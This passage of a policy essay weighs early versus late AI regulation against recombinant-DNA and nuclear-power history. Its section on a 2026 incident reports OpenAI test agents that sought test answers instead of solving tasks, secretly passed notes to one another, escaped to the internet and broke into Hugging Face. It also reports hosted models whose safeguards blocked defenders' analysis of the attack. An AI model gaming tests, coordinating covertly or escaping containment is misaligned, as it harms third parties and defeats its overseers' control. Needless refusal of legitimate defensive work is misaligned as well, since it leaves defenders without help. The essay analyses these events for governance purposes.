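Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. An earlier version, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes, added that waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if abilities improved in sudden leaps. This is Ball's first belief, stated as a possibility that governments should prepare for.

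Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so the evidence dilemma does not by itself favour acting early. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell go further in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect whole classes of risk, and that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose that the first rules should produce evidence by helping people identify and study the risks.

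The historical comparison is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it does not show that they are wrong to ask, since people have also demanded evidence for fears that proved baseless. The remedy is more useful because Ball could accept much of it. Both sides can support a rule meant to find out whether stricter rules are necessary. They still disagree about what to do if the findings remain ambiguous.

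In October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months, saying that the window for preventing risks in advance was closing fast. That period ended in April 2026 without a catastrophe, which counts against a literal reading of the deadline. But Anthropic was describing how long governments had to prepare, and preparation can be overdue before anything has gone wrong. The warning would have been easier to test if the company had said what governments would no longer be able to do after the deadline.

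### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is an attempt to satisfy both sides. A developer or government promises that if a model shows a certain ability, a certain safeguard will apply. Holden Karnofsky popularised the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. In his main example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help, and would have to delay if the safeguard was not ready.

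This addresses much of Ball's objection, because the safeguard imposes little burden until the danger appears. It also lets the government respond faster, since people have already debated and written the rule. It sets the kind of limit Kapoor and Narayanan asked Thompson for, at least for the abilities on the list.

Companies have put a version of if-then commitments into practice. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies added the safeguards because they could not show that their models were safe, even though none had shown that its model was dangerous in this way. An if-then commitment can therefore work like permissionless innovation while a model is far from the threshold,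 and like the precautionary principle once it comes close.

The arrangement depends on a list of abilities drawn up in advance, so it offers no protection against a harm missing from that list. It also relies on tests, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. Most of the frameworks are voluntary, so a company under pressure can rewrite its own.

### The Hugging Face incident

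In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had turned off the usual safeguards to see their full ability. The agents tried to obtain the test answers instead of solving the tasks.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how this developed. The agents could reach only a few services. One was a shared store of software packages, which they used to leave one another notes and to get out to the internet. Some tasks may have been impossible. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes came from those 198.

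| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent, given a training task it could not complete, tried to get internet access through the store and failed | OpenAI mentions no alert |
| 12–26 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another, and some reached the internet | An internal team saw notes and forbidden internet access around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the store and probed the network | After an alert, on-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it did not have to stop |
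| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the store unavailable | Responders found the break-in and took the store offline |
| 8–9 July | After OpenAI resumed testing, agents found new ways to leave notes and reach the internet | OpenAI mentions no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |

The first warning signs therefore appeared about nine weeks before the break-in. OpenAI staff saw some of the signs more than six weeks before it and others two weeks before. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise what the notes meant when responders dealt with the July outage. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) that he did not know why leading AI companies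 failed to examine their agents' logs, which he considered basic monitoring.

People outside OpenAI learned of the danger only after the harm had occurred. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI connected the incident to its own model on 20 July and announced this the next day. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) take the episode as evidence that the United States needs better requirements for sharing such information.

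The general warning was much older. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this. Van der Merwe and colleagues' 2024 hypothetical, in which a worm escapes while a company tests its model, is uncomfortably close to what happened. According to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), an article in Fortune, people often dismissed such predictions as hypothetical or alarmist.

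### How serious it was

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the machines or processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, copied four private code repositories, took credentials and gained administrator access to one of its computer clusters. They also copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. It reported the intrusion to the police. This was a serious crime by the standards of human hackers, but neither company's account describes damage approaching $500 million.

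On its face, this is evidence against Ball's first belief. The agents' behaviour got worse over two months, and the victim could contain the first major break-in. A government that had been watching would have had time to act before a catastrophe, as Ball predicted.

This is limited evidence for two reasons. First, the agents were looking for the answers to a test and could have done far more damage with the access they had gained, so the modest harm may reflect their goal more than their capabilities. Second, once inside, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. A two-month warning period is of little use if nobody recognises the warnings until the last few hours.

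Security specialists disagree about how new the attack was. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for AI developers, told Fortune that the hack was clear evidence that society does not know how to build more powerful agents in a fully safe way. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* found the attack's speed and autonomy new, but not its methods, and recommended familiar remedies such as short-lived credentials. If SANS is right, better ordinary security would have stopped much of the attack, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

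Hugging Face's experience also shows that a precaution can hinder defence. When its staff asked leading hosted models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran an open-weight model on their own computers. A ban on capable open-weight models would have removed that option.

### Control inside the company

The incident does more to weaken Ball's reasons for rejecting the second belief. He had considered the possibility that private developers would control their models poorly, but he was thinking about customers. OpenAI never intended to release its most active model, so the company was both developer and user, and no customer was there to watch.

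His reasoning holds up better for released models. OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, after the fact, but they suggest that control was weakest before release.

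Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests in 2026, and Ball had written that he would be surprised if Anthropic were less careful than OpenAI. In the Hugging Face case, the loss of control was temporary. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and had halted all work with the main model by 25 July. It could do this because it still held the only copies that mattered.

Ball's expectation about open-weight developers remains partly untested. They do follow quickly, three to seven months behind by the estimates given earlier. But nobody knows whether they would hold back a model after a rival's had proved catastrophic, because no model has yet done so. His reassurance also depended on companies such as Meta and Mistral caring about their investors and reputations, and a developer that cared less about either could behave differently.

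The incident also exposes a gap in if-then commitments. OpenAI was running the kind of test that would show whether the "if" had been met, and had removed safeguards to get an accurate answer. A commitment that applies only after the result comes in does not cover the test itself. The developer would have to base its containment on a forecast of what the model might be able to do, with a generous margin, and tighten it as soon as an agent did something like what one of OpenAI's did on 8 May.

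## How recombinant DNA research was restricted early and then freed

When biologists learned to move genes between species in the 1970s, they had to choose safeguards based on a forecast of the risks. They began with strict limits, and about five years later the US government exempted most of the work.

In recombinant DNA research, scientists use an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and join it to a piece of DNA from another organism. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA every time it divides.

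### From a telephone call to Asilomar

The first objection came in 1971 and concerned a single experiment. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in small laboratory animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a course Mertz attended, warned Berg that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*), and Mertz gave up the experiment.

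By 1973 other researchers had made the technique much easier, and biologists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. In July 1974 the Academy's committee, led by Berg, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. As *Trust in Science* explains, one kind put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into plasmids, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself.

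About 150 people from 15 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how recombinant DNA research should proceed. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous should wait.

### Graded containment

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American research, turned this agreement into guidelines on 23 June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary microbiology laboratory practice, to P4, an isolated laboratory where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment relied on organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. EK1 was *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not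 normally settle in the gut. EK2 was a weakened version of K-12, for example one that needed nutrients scarce in nature, and EK3 was an EK2 version that had also passed tests in animals or people.

Each experiment with K-12 required both a level of physical containment (P) and a level of biological containment (EK). Unsorted DNA from a bird required P3 and EK2, but a scientist who purified one fragment to 99% and showed that it carried no harmful genes could go down one step on either scale. Unsorted DNA from adult primates required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. In January 1977 nobody had yet submitted an EK3 organism for approval, so only the few P4 laboratories could do this work.

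The guidelines banned some experiments, such as cloning genes for botulinum toxin or releasing engineered organisms into the environment. Because the hazards were speculative, containment levels were to be "set high initially" and changed only when substantial new information emerged.

### Cambridge and Congress

Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, imposed its own restrictions. In the summer of 1976 its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held hearings on a P3 laboratory that Harvard wanted to build, and the city council imposed a moratorium. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) says it lasted three months, while *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot) says six. A board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January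 1977 it recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed in February and banned P4 work.

Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that they ranged from a total moratorium to licences for researchers and laboratories. One major bill in each house got through committee, but neither reached the floor. Scientists had lobbied hard against them, and legislators lost interest as fears about the research subsided.

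### The relaxation

Within six months, the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, thought the guidelines clearly needed revision. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The NIH still took another eighteen months to issue new rules.

In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson blames part of the delay in revising the guidelines on his own agency, the NIH. It had promised to revise them often but had not set out a procedure for doing so, so opponents of the research could attack the way it changed the rules. The NIH published drafts in September 1977 and July 1978 and held a hearing after each. The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, and later changes came much faster.

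| Revision | What the NIH changed |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Exempted the experiments it judged least hazardous, lowered containment for most others and added a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lowered physical containment for some K-12 experiments and let many K-12 researchers notify a local committee instead of the NIH |
| November 1980 | Lowered physical containment for work with other host cells and changed the notification rules again |
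| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, but required prior review only for certain experiments |

By Johnson's figures, about 80% of all studies used K-12, so the 1981 exemption freed most of the field, but it came four years after the Falmouth workshop. In the earlier worked example, a government repeals a strict rule as soon as it learns that the technology is harmless. Here, even though the agency was willing to relax its rules, researchers still carried much of the burden for years after the experts had agreed.

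### What made revision possible

Guidelines were easier to change than a statute because the NIH could revise them without going back to Congress. Fredrickson feared that more formal procedures would leave less room to respond to new information. But the thirty months without a revision show that an informal rule can also be hard to change if nobody has agreed how to do it. From December 1978, anyone could propose a change. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met to discuss it in public and vote. An official then made the decision. According to Talbot, this process produced a revision about every three months.

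The committee started with 14 members, all scientists. The NIH later expanded it to 25 and required at least six to know about fields such as law, public health or the environment. The guidelines had force because agencies could make compliance a condition of research funding.

The NIH also paid for experiments to measure the risks. Opponents sued to block one of these studies, but in March 1978 a judge refused. If they had won, the restrictions would have stayed in place partly because no one could collect the evidence against them. However, the NIH did not adopt a full programme of risk experiments until September 1979, so it based its first big relaxation mainly on what specialists already knew about K-12.

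It also helped that the researchers were a fairly small community using similar methods, so a finding about one strain of bacteria applied to thousands of experiments. The guidelines asked scientists to describe their containment measures when they published results.

### Whether the limits were worth their cost

In 1976 nobody could rule out the main fear. K-12 does not settle in the gut, but Singer noted that it survives passing through and might transfer a plasmid to bacteria that do live there. If such bacteria had spread, nobody could have recalled them. The risk was a good reason for a pause and some containment.

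The specific containment levels are harder to defend. Researchers could handle SV40 itself under conditions equivalent to P2, but they generally needed P4 if they used a defective form of the virus to carry foreign DNA and the experiment produced virus particles. The combination might have had new properties, but millions of people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 in the 1950s, with no sign of harm by the time Singer wrote. Fredrickson later admitted that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules should have consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Some of the ignorance was therefore avoidable, whereas Collingridge's knowledge horn assumes that nobody has the information.

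The limits delayed research. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space at MIT and in New York while they waited for their own. Walter Gilbert, who was trying to clone the insulin gene, took his experiments to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research centre. But the limits did not prevent the most valuable early application, the production of human insulin in bacteria, which Genentech, founded in 1976, achieved by September 1978. Genentech had avoided the strictest rules by building the gene chemically, so its bacteria received no unknown fragments of human DNA. Yi argues that the restrictions may have decided who won the race to make insulin this way.

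It is more doubtful that the rules prevented any harm. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI policy, credits Asilomar's containment rules with enabling decades of research without a documented public health incident. But no incident followed when the NIH relaxed the rules either. Talbot wrote in 1983, two years after the K-12 exemption, that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without revealing an actual hazard. There had also been lapses. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, and in 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge. The spill caused a political crisis for the firm but no known outbreak.

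The strict limits on ordinary K-12 experiments therefore probably prevented very little. The record provides less evidence about the experiments people feared most, such as cloning toxin genes, because the NIH relaxed the rules first where experts saw the least danger.

*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, an assessment written for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, calls the early fears "greatly overstated". The original caution was not necessarily a mistake, because a precaution can be worth taking against a danger that is probably not real. Adopting the rules without a way to change them was a clearer mistake.

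### What the organisers left out

The scientists who ran Asilomar decided what it would discuss. In his opening remarks, David Baltimore excluded the genetic engineering of humans and the use of recombinant DNA in weapons. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty banning engineered microbes for military purposes, but the organisers left it out. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, adds that the Soviet Union had already started a secret weapons programme using recombinant DNA.

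A statement from Asilomar would probably not have stopped that programme. A 1972 convention already prohibited biological weapons, and the NIH committee gave this as its reason in 1982 for not adding a ban of its own. Containment worked, or at least did no lasting damage, as a policy against accidents by scientists who wanted to avoid them. But because Asilomar did not address weapons, the case offers little evidence about deliberate misuse, which is one of the main worries about frontier AI.

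The organisers also considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but decided against it after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research. Commercial interests were mostly out of sight. Few participants knew that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The narrow agenda helped a divided group agree on containment in three and a half days, but it also let the people who wanted to do the research decide which of its risks to consider.

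Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy is this model of scientific self-regulation rather than any specific rule. The organisers of the February 2025 anniversary meeting tried to correct the omissions by bringing together 300 people from six continents. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists biological weapons and AI among the topics.

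### Companies outside the guidelines

The NIH had little power over companies it did not fund. In 1980 it created a voluntary scheme for them, and 51 companies had registered their safety committees by 1983, according to Talbot. Some also asked for approval before growing engineered bacteria in batches of more than ten litres.

Local governments had more power, and some companies came to favour local regulation. When Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980, it discovered that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance two years earlier. The company helped to revive it, accepting inspections and health monitoring in return for a permit that did not need annual renewal. The Genetics Institute first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up because of strong opposition. After another dispute in Boston, it settled in Cambridge in 1982.

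Only the federal rules became looser. Scheffler counts ninety communities around Boston that had passed their own rules by 2024, while the area became the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world. The rules may not have caused this growth, since the companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, but the growth does show that a firm about to spend millions on a building may prefer a strict rule it can plan around to a lenient one that might change.

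### The comparison with frontier AI

The NIH could attach conditions to grants because the government paid for most of the early research. Private companies pay to train frontier models, so OpenAI and Anthropic are more like Biogen than like Berg's laboratory in this respect. A government can put conditions on its contracts, but a company with many other customers can turn them down. The government needs legislation to bind every developer, and it then has to write into the law the flexibility that the NIH eventually built into its guidelines.

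In the early years of both technologies, a small number of organisations could stop the work. The city of Cambridge could stop Harvard's research because Harvard needed a building for it, and frontier AI developers need very large buildings. An escaped model is harder to contain than an escaped bacterium. Biologists could weaken E. coli K-12 so that it would die outside the laboratory, but a stolen or published model runs on anyone's computers, and nobody has built a safeguard equivalent to EK2 that the people who obtain the model could not remove.

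Safety testing was also easier in biology than it is in AI. K-12 was the same organism in 1981 as in 1977, so one conclusion about it could free four-fifths of the research. Test results for one AI model may not hold for the next, so a regulator who copied the NIH's method would have to repeat much of the assessment for each generation of models and might never reach a finding as general as Falmouth's.

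Competition weakened compliance even in biology, where far less money was at stake than in AI. The San Francisco researchers broke the NIH rules within eight months of the rules' publication, while racing to clone the insulin gene. An observer in a laboratory there wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech used a synthetic gene, which the rules did not cover. This was legitimate and probably safer, but it shows how quickly a competitor will look for a way around a rule.

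For the same reason, Asilomar is weak support for a lasting ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept prohibitions on research. They did accept a moratorium, but it covered only certain experiments and lasted seven months, and most of those who observed it expected to resume work. Fredrickson recalled that the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were already weakening by the spring of 1976.

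The order of steps in the laboratory is the feature that carries over best to AI. Scientists had to have containment in place before they made the organism, and they could reduce it only after showing that the organism was harmless. An AI developer could likewise begin testing a new model in strict isolation and relax that isolation in stages, with a second barrier in case the first failed. In July 2026 OpenAI did roughly the opposite when it removed a model's safeguards before it had secured the test environment.

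In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) suggests the recombinant DNA model as a whole for AI that is widely accessible but might pose great risks. For AI that could do broad harm and needs large resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor, Vermeer suggests using the international controls on nuclear technology as the model instead.

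## Nuclear power and the cost of early commitment

Vermeer was thinking of the international controls that keep nuclear material out of weapons, whereas Collingridge's leading case was the domestic history of nuclear power. People cite that history as a warning against building too soon and as a warning against regulating too hard, but a government can make either mistake without the other. It commits too early if it settles on one reactor design and supports many copies before anyone knows how well the design works. It mistimes its rules if they come before anyone needs them, after the harm, or halfway through construction. The United States committed early, in the 1950s and 1960s, which probably caused some of its later trouble with regulation.

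### A submarine engine becomes the standard reactor

A reactor splits uranium atoms, which release heat and neutrons. A material called a moderator slows the neutrons so that they split more atoms, and a coolant carries away the heat to make steam for a turbine. In a light-water reactor, ordinary water does both jobs. Engineers in the early 1950s could also have chosen reactors that used heavy water (which contains a heavier form of hydrogen), graphite cooled by gas, or a liquid metal coolant.

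Nobody could tell on paper which reactor design was best. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, cites a 1954 summary of cost studies in which one type of light-water reactor had the lowest estimated cost, at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour. A fast breeder was next at 6.5, and a sodium-cooled graphite reactor was the most expensive at 10.3. According to the summary, even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty.

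The US Navy chose light-water reactors to power its submarines and developed them heavily. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency responsible for nuclear technology, wanted more research before anyone built a civilian power station at Shippingport, but it lost the argument, and Shippingport got a light-water reactor too. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. Westinghouse and General Electric had by then finished or started eight power reactors in Europe and the United States.

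Cowan attributes what followed to increasing returns, meaning that a technology improves as more people use it. He cites an estimate that completing the first plant reduced the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second reduced it by another 4%. Suppose a light-water plant costs 100 at first and a rival design would cost 90. After two light-water plants, the next costs about 84, so a utility comparing prices orders light water again. Building two plants of the rival design would have cut its cost to about 76, but no utility has a reason to pay 90 for the first one so that later customers can pay less.

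The manufacturers widened this lead with fixed-price contracts, under which they covered any unforeseen costs. In 1963 General Electric promised power from its Oyster Creek station at 60% below the cost the AEC had quoted the year before. US government subsidies in Europe also helped, because they covered only types of reactor that Americans had tested. European buyers took American orders as evidence that light water worked, and their own orders then reassured the Americans.

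Light water may not have been much worse than its rivals. Heavy-water reactors had performed better on average by 1987, but the comparison does not adjust for differences such as how strictly each country regulated its reactors. Lock-in was also incomplete, because Canada kept its heavy-water design and Britain built gas-cooled reactors. The stronger criticism is that the United States stopped comparing designs before it had the evidence to choose, so nobody knows how much better another design would have been.

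### Orders ahead of experience

Utilities then ordered reactors much larger than those they had experience running. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was designed to produce 926. Cowan notes that buyers relied on manufacturers' claims of enormous savings from the next, bigger generation, and that these claims proved far from true.

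Long construction times make this kind of mistake hard to correct. If utilities order three reactors a year and each takes eight years to build, 24 are under way before the first one produces electricity. A fault that appears in its first year of operation must then be corrected in two dozen unfinished reactors. If each reactor took one year to build, only three would need changing.

Collingridge's hedging circle explains why planners kept ordering plants anyway. Planners worry more about shortages than surplus, so they forecast demand generously. Large plants take so long to build that planners have to order them based on the forecast. Once the plants are running, consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which makes the forecast look correct and justifies the next one. Genus and Stirling add that expanding the existing system then appears safer than investing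 in smaller, scattered sources or in using less energy.

The American record fits the first half of the circle better than the second. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, the federal Energy Information Administration expected 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the country had only 98. Demand fell short of the forecast, and utilities abandoned many half-built reactors. Extra supply creates demand only if people can afford it, and these reactors were becoming very expensive.

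### A regulator with two jobs

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote the new industry and keep it safe. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) describes a close alliance between the utilities, the AEC and the congressional committee that oversaw it. Opponents thought the agency secretive and too quick to dismiss safety concerns.

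The alliance broke up in the 1970s. In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the AEC had to prepare its own statement of each reactor's environmental effects instead of relying on the utility's. Licensing stopped for 18 months while the agency changed its procedures. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political battles.

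In January 1972 the AEC opened hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to prevent a meltdown if the normal cooling fails. The hearings lasted a year and a half and produced over 20,000 pages of testimony. Critics accused the agency of hiding its own engineers' doubts and intimidating staff who disagreed. The AEC adopted stricter criteria and, unusually, applied them to reactors that already had licences. Congress abolished the agency in 1974 and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975.

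The Calvert Cliffs ruling slowed licensing considerably. Construction permit reviews averaged 14 months for permits issued before the ruling, 40 months for applications pending at the time, and 33 months for later applications. Meanwhile, staff were rapidly publishing guidance on how to meet the rules, with 36 new guides in 1973 and 30 revisions in 1978.

Benson reports a 1979 study by Cohen, which found that permit hearings took about 11 months longer when protesters raised an objection about accidents. Officials rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections at the hearings, and Cohen concluded that the main cause of the delay was the regulator's own uncertainty about whether the reactors were safe. Officials had good reason to be uncertain, since utilities had ordered reactors several times larger than any with an operating record. The early commitment therefore helps to explain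 the turbulent regulation, because the NRC had to work out its rules while the plants were being built.

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused licensing until February 1980, required more documentation and stationed inspectors at construction sites. But most of the change in licensing had come earlier. Review times began rising in the late 1960s, and *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) notes that 40% of all US reactor cancellations came before the accident.

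### How much of the cost came from regulation

Everyone in this debate agrees that American reactors became far more expensive. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined 107 US plants and found that the cost of a new one more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Differences between designs do not explain the increase. For four standard designs that utilities built in large numbers, the first plant was the cheapest in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth. Early commitment was supposed to lower costs through learning, but any learning that occurred was not enough to outweigh whatever was pushing costs up.

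Forecasters were slow to account for this. In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, Koomey and Hultman (2007) compared new projections with the cost of electricity from 99 US reactors. They thought some projections needed extra justification because they were so far below the historical medians.

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) argued that the American experience was unusual. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". Costs in South Korea fell steadily. The Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, notes that South Korea began by importing large reactors and that a single utility designs, builds and runs all its plants.

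Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied within weeks. They objected mainly that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. The omission matters most when construction is slow. Suppose a plant needs $5 billion of labour and materials, borrowed in equal yearly amounts at 8% interest. The total is about $5.9 billion if construction takes five years and about $7.2 billion if it takes ten, though the overnight cost is the same. Koomey and colleagues also argued that the study's French figures were too low (€73 billion, against €106 billion with interest and some omitted items) and that South Korea's figures came from its own utility without an independent audit. In their reading, costs rose almost everywhere from the 1970s onwards.

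They are right that the comparison should include interest, and including it would probably make the American record look even worse. But their reply does not explain why costs rose so much faster in the United States than elsewhere, which is the more useful question for judging American regulation.

Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the cost of one standard plant into 61 items and found that indirect expenses, such as engineering services and site supervision, caused 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* connects the rise in indirect expenses partly to design changes that the NRC ordered during construction. A 1988 government database supports that connection but also lists other causes, including companies' reactions to the new rules and low worker morale. The 72% therefore may not equal the share due to regulation, although people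 sometimes treat it that way.

The study's only estimate of the effect of safety regulation is for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in. Inspections and other on-site safety checks accounted for about 30% of the rise in that building's direct cost from 1976 to 2017. Redesign accounted for roughly another 30%, and most of the rest came from declining on-site performance, due to problems such as missing tools and materials. The redesign was partly for safety too, so 30% may be too low for this building. Regulation's share for the whole plant is also uncertain, because the building's direct costs were only 3–4% of the total in 1976 and 1987.

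So regulation explains a substantial part of the increase, but nobody has measured how much. Changes in the rules may have mattered as much as their strictness, because a strict rule is much cheaper to meet when engineers know about it before they start designing than when it is introduced halfway through construction. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* says that about a third of the US fleet was under construction at the time of Three Mile Island, and that the costs of those plants rose sharply.

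Collingridge's advice to keep several options open needs some refinement for nuclear power. American utilities bought dozens of plant designs from four competing manufacturers. This variety made it harder to learn from one plant to the next, and it gave the utilities no real alternative because nearly all the designs were light-water reactors. If its figures are reliable, South Korea did better by waiting until others had tested a technology and then building it in a consistent way.

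### Deaths from nuclear power and coal

The safety record is much better than people in the 1970s feared. Parson gives estimates of deaths from the three best-known accidents, along with two for American coal:

| Source of harm | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None expected from radiation |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 35 soon afterwards, and about 4,000 later from cancer |
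| Fukushima, 2011 | Close to none from radiation, and about 50 from the evacuation |
| US coal-fired power, 2004 | 23,600 in the year |
| US coal-fired power, 2010 | 13,200 in the year |

The early figure of 50 deaths from the Fukushima evacuation covers ill and elderly people. Fukushima Prefecture has since recorded more than 2,000 deaths related to the disaster's aftermath, a much broader category. If the evacuation caused even a fraction of these, the precaution may have killed more people than the radiation did.

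Coal also produced more electricity than nuclear power did, but not enough to explain the difference in deaths. Parson calculates that three Chernobyls a year in the United States would have killed fewer people there than coal did in 2010.

One reading is that strict rules worked. Benson compared US reactors from 1984 to 2020 and found that those whose operating licence reviews took 1% longer had 0.4% fewer reported safety incidents. If that ratio held for larger differences, reactors whose reviews took twice as long would have about a quarter fewer incidents. He does not claim that longer reviews caused the difference. Most of the incidents were minor, such as unplanned shutdowns, so they are evidence of how carefully companies ran their plants but only indirect evidence about meltdowns.

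According to the rival reading, the rules made nuclear power too expensive even though it was safer than coal, and people died from coal smoke as a result. AI Impacts, in its case study *nuclear power*, estimates that resistance to the technology causes thousands or tens of thousands of deaths a year in some countries, and costs them billions of dollars. That estimate covers every kind of resistance, not only licensing. Many cancelled American plants would have failed anyway because of high interest rates and weak demand. Nuclear power's safety record comes from plants that operated under strict rules, so it cannot show that lightly regulated plants would have been as safe.

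Both readings can be partly true. The rules may have prevented accidents while total deaths from electricity generation went up, because regulators were much stricter with nuclear power than with coal. Coal deaths fell between 2004 and 2010, which Parson attributes to tighter controls. This suggests that stricter rules would have saved the most lives if applied to coal, but an agency that regulates only reactors has no reason to compare the two.

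### How long the rules lasted

The basic system lasted about half a century. In 1989 the NRC created a single licence to build and run a reactor, so that utilities would no longer have to wait for permission to use a plant they had already finished. Larger changes began in 2024, when the ADVANCE Act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months and to overhaul its rules in the same period, with the aim of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050.

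One reason for the delay is that hardly anyone was applying to build reactors. Benson finds that the NRC issued and revised few guides on reactor design and construction between 1979 and the early 2000s, and that revisions picked up when companies became interested in building again. By contrast, biologists who disliked the recombinant DNA rules were still doing research and kept asking for changes. If a rule helps to end an activity, fewer people remain to complain about it, and there is less new experience to show that it is too strict.

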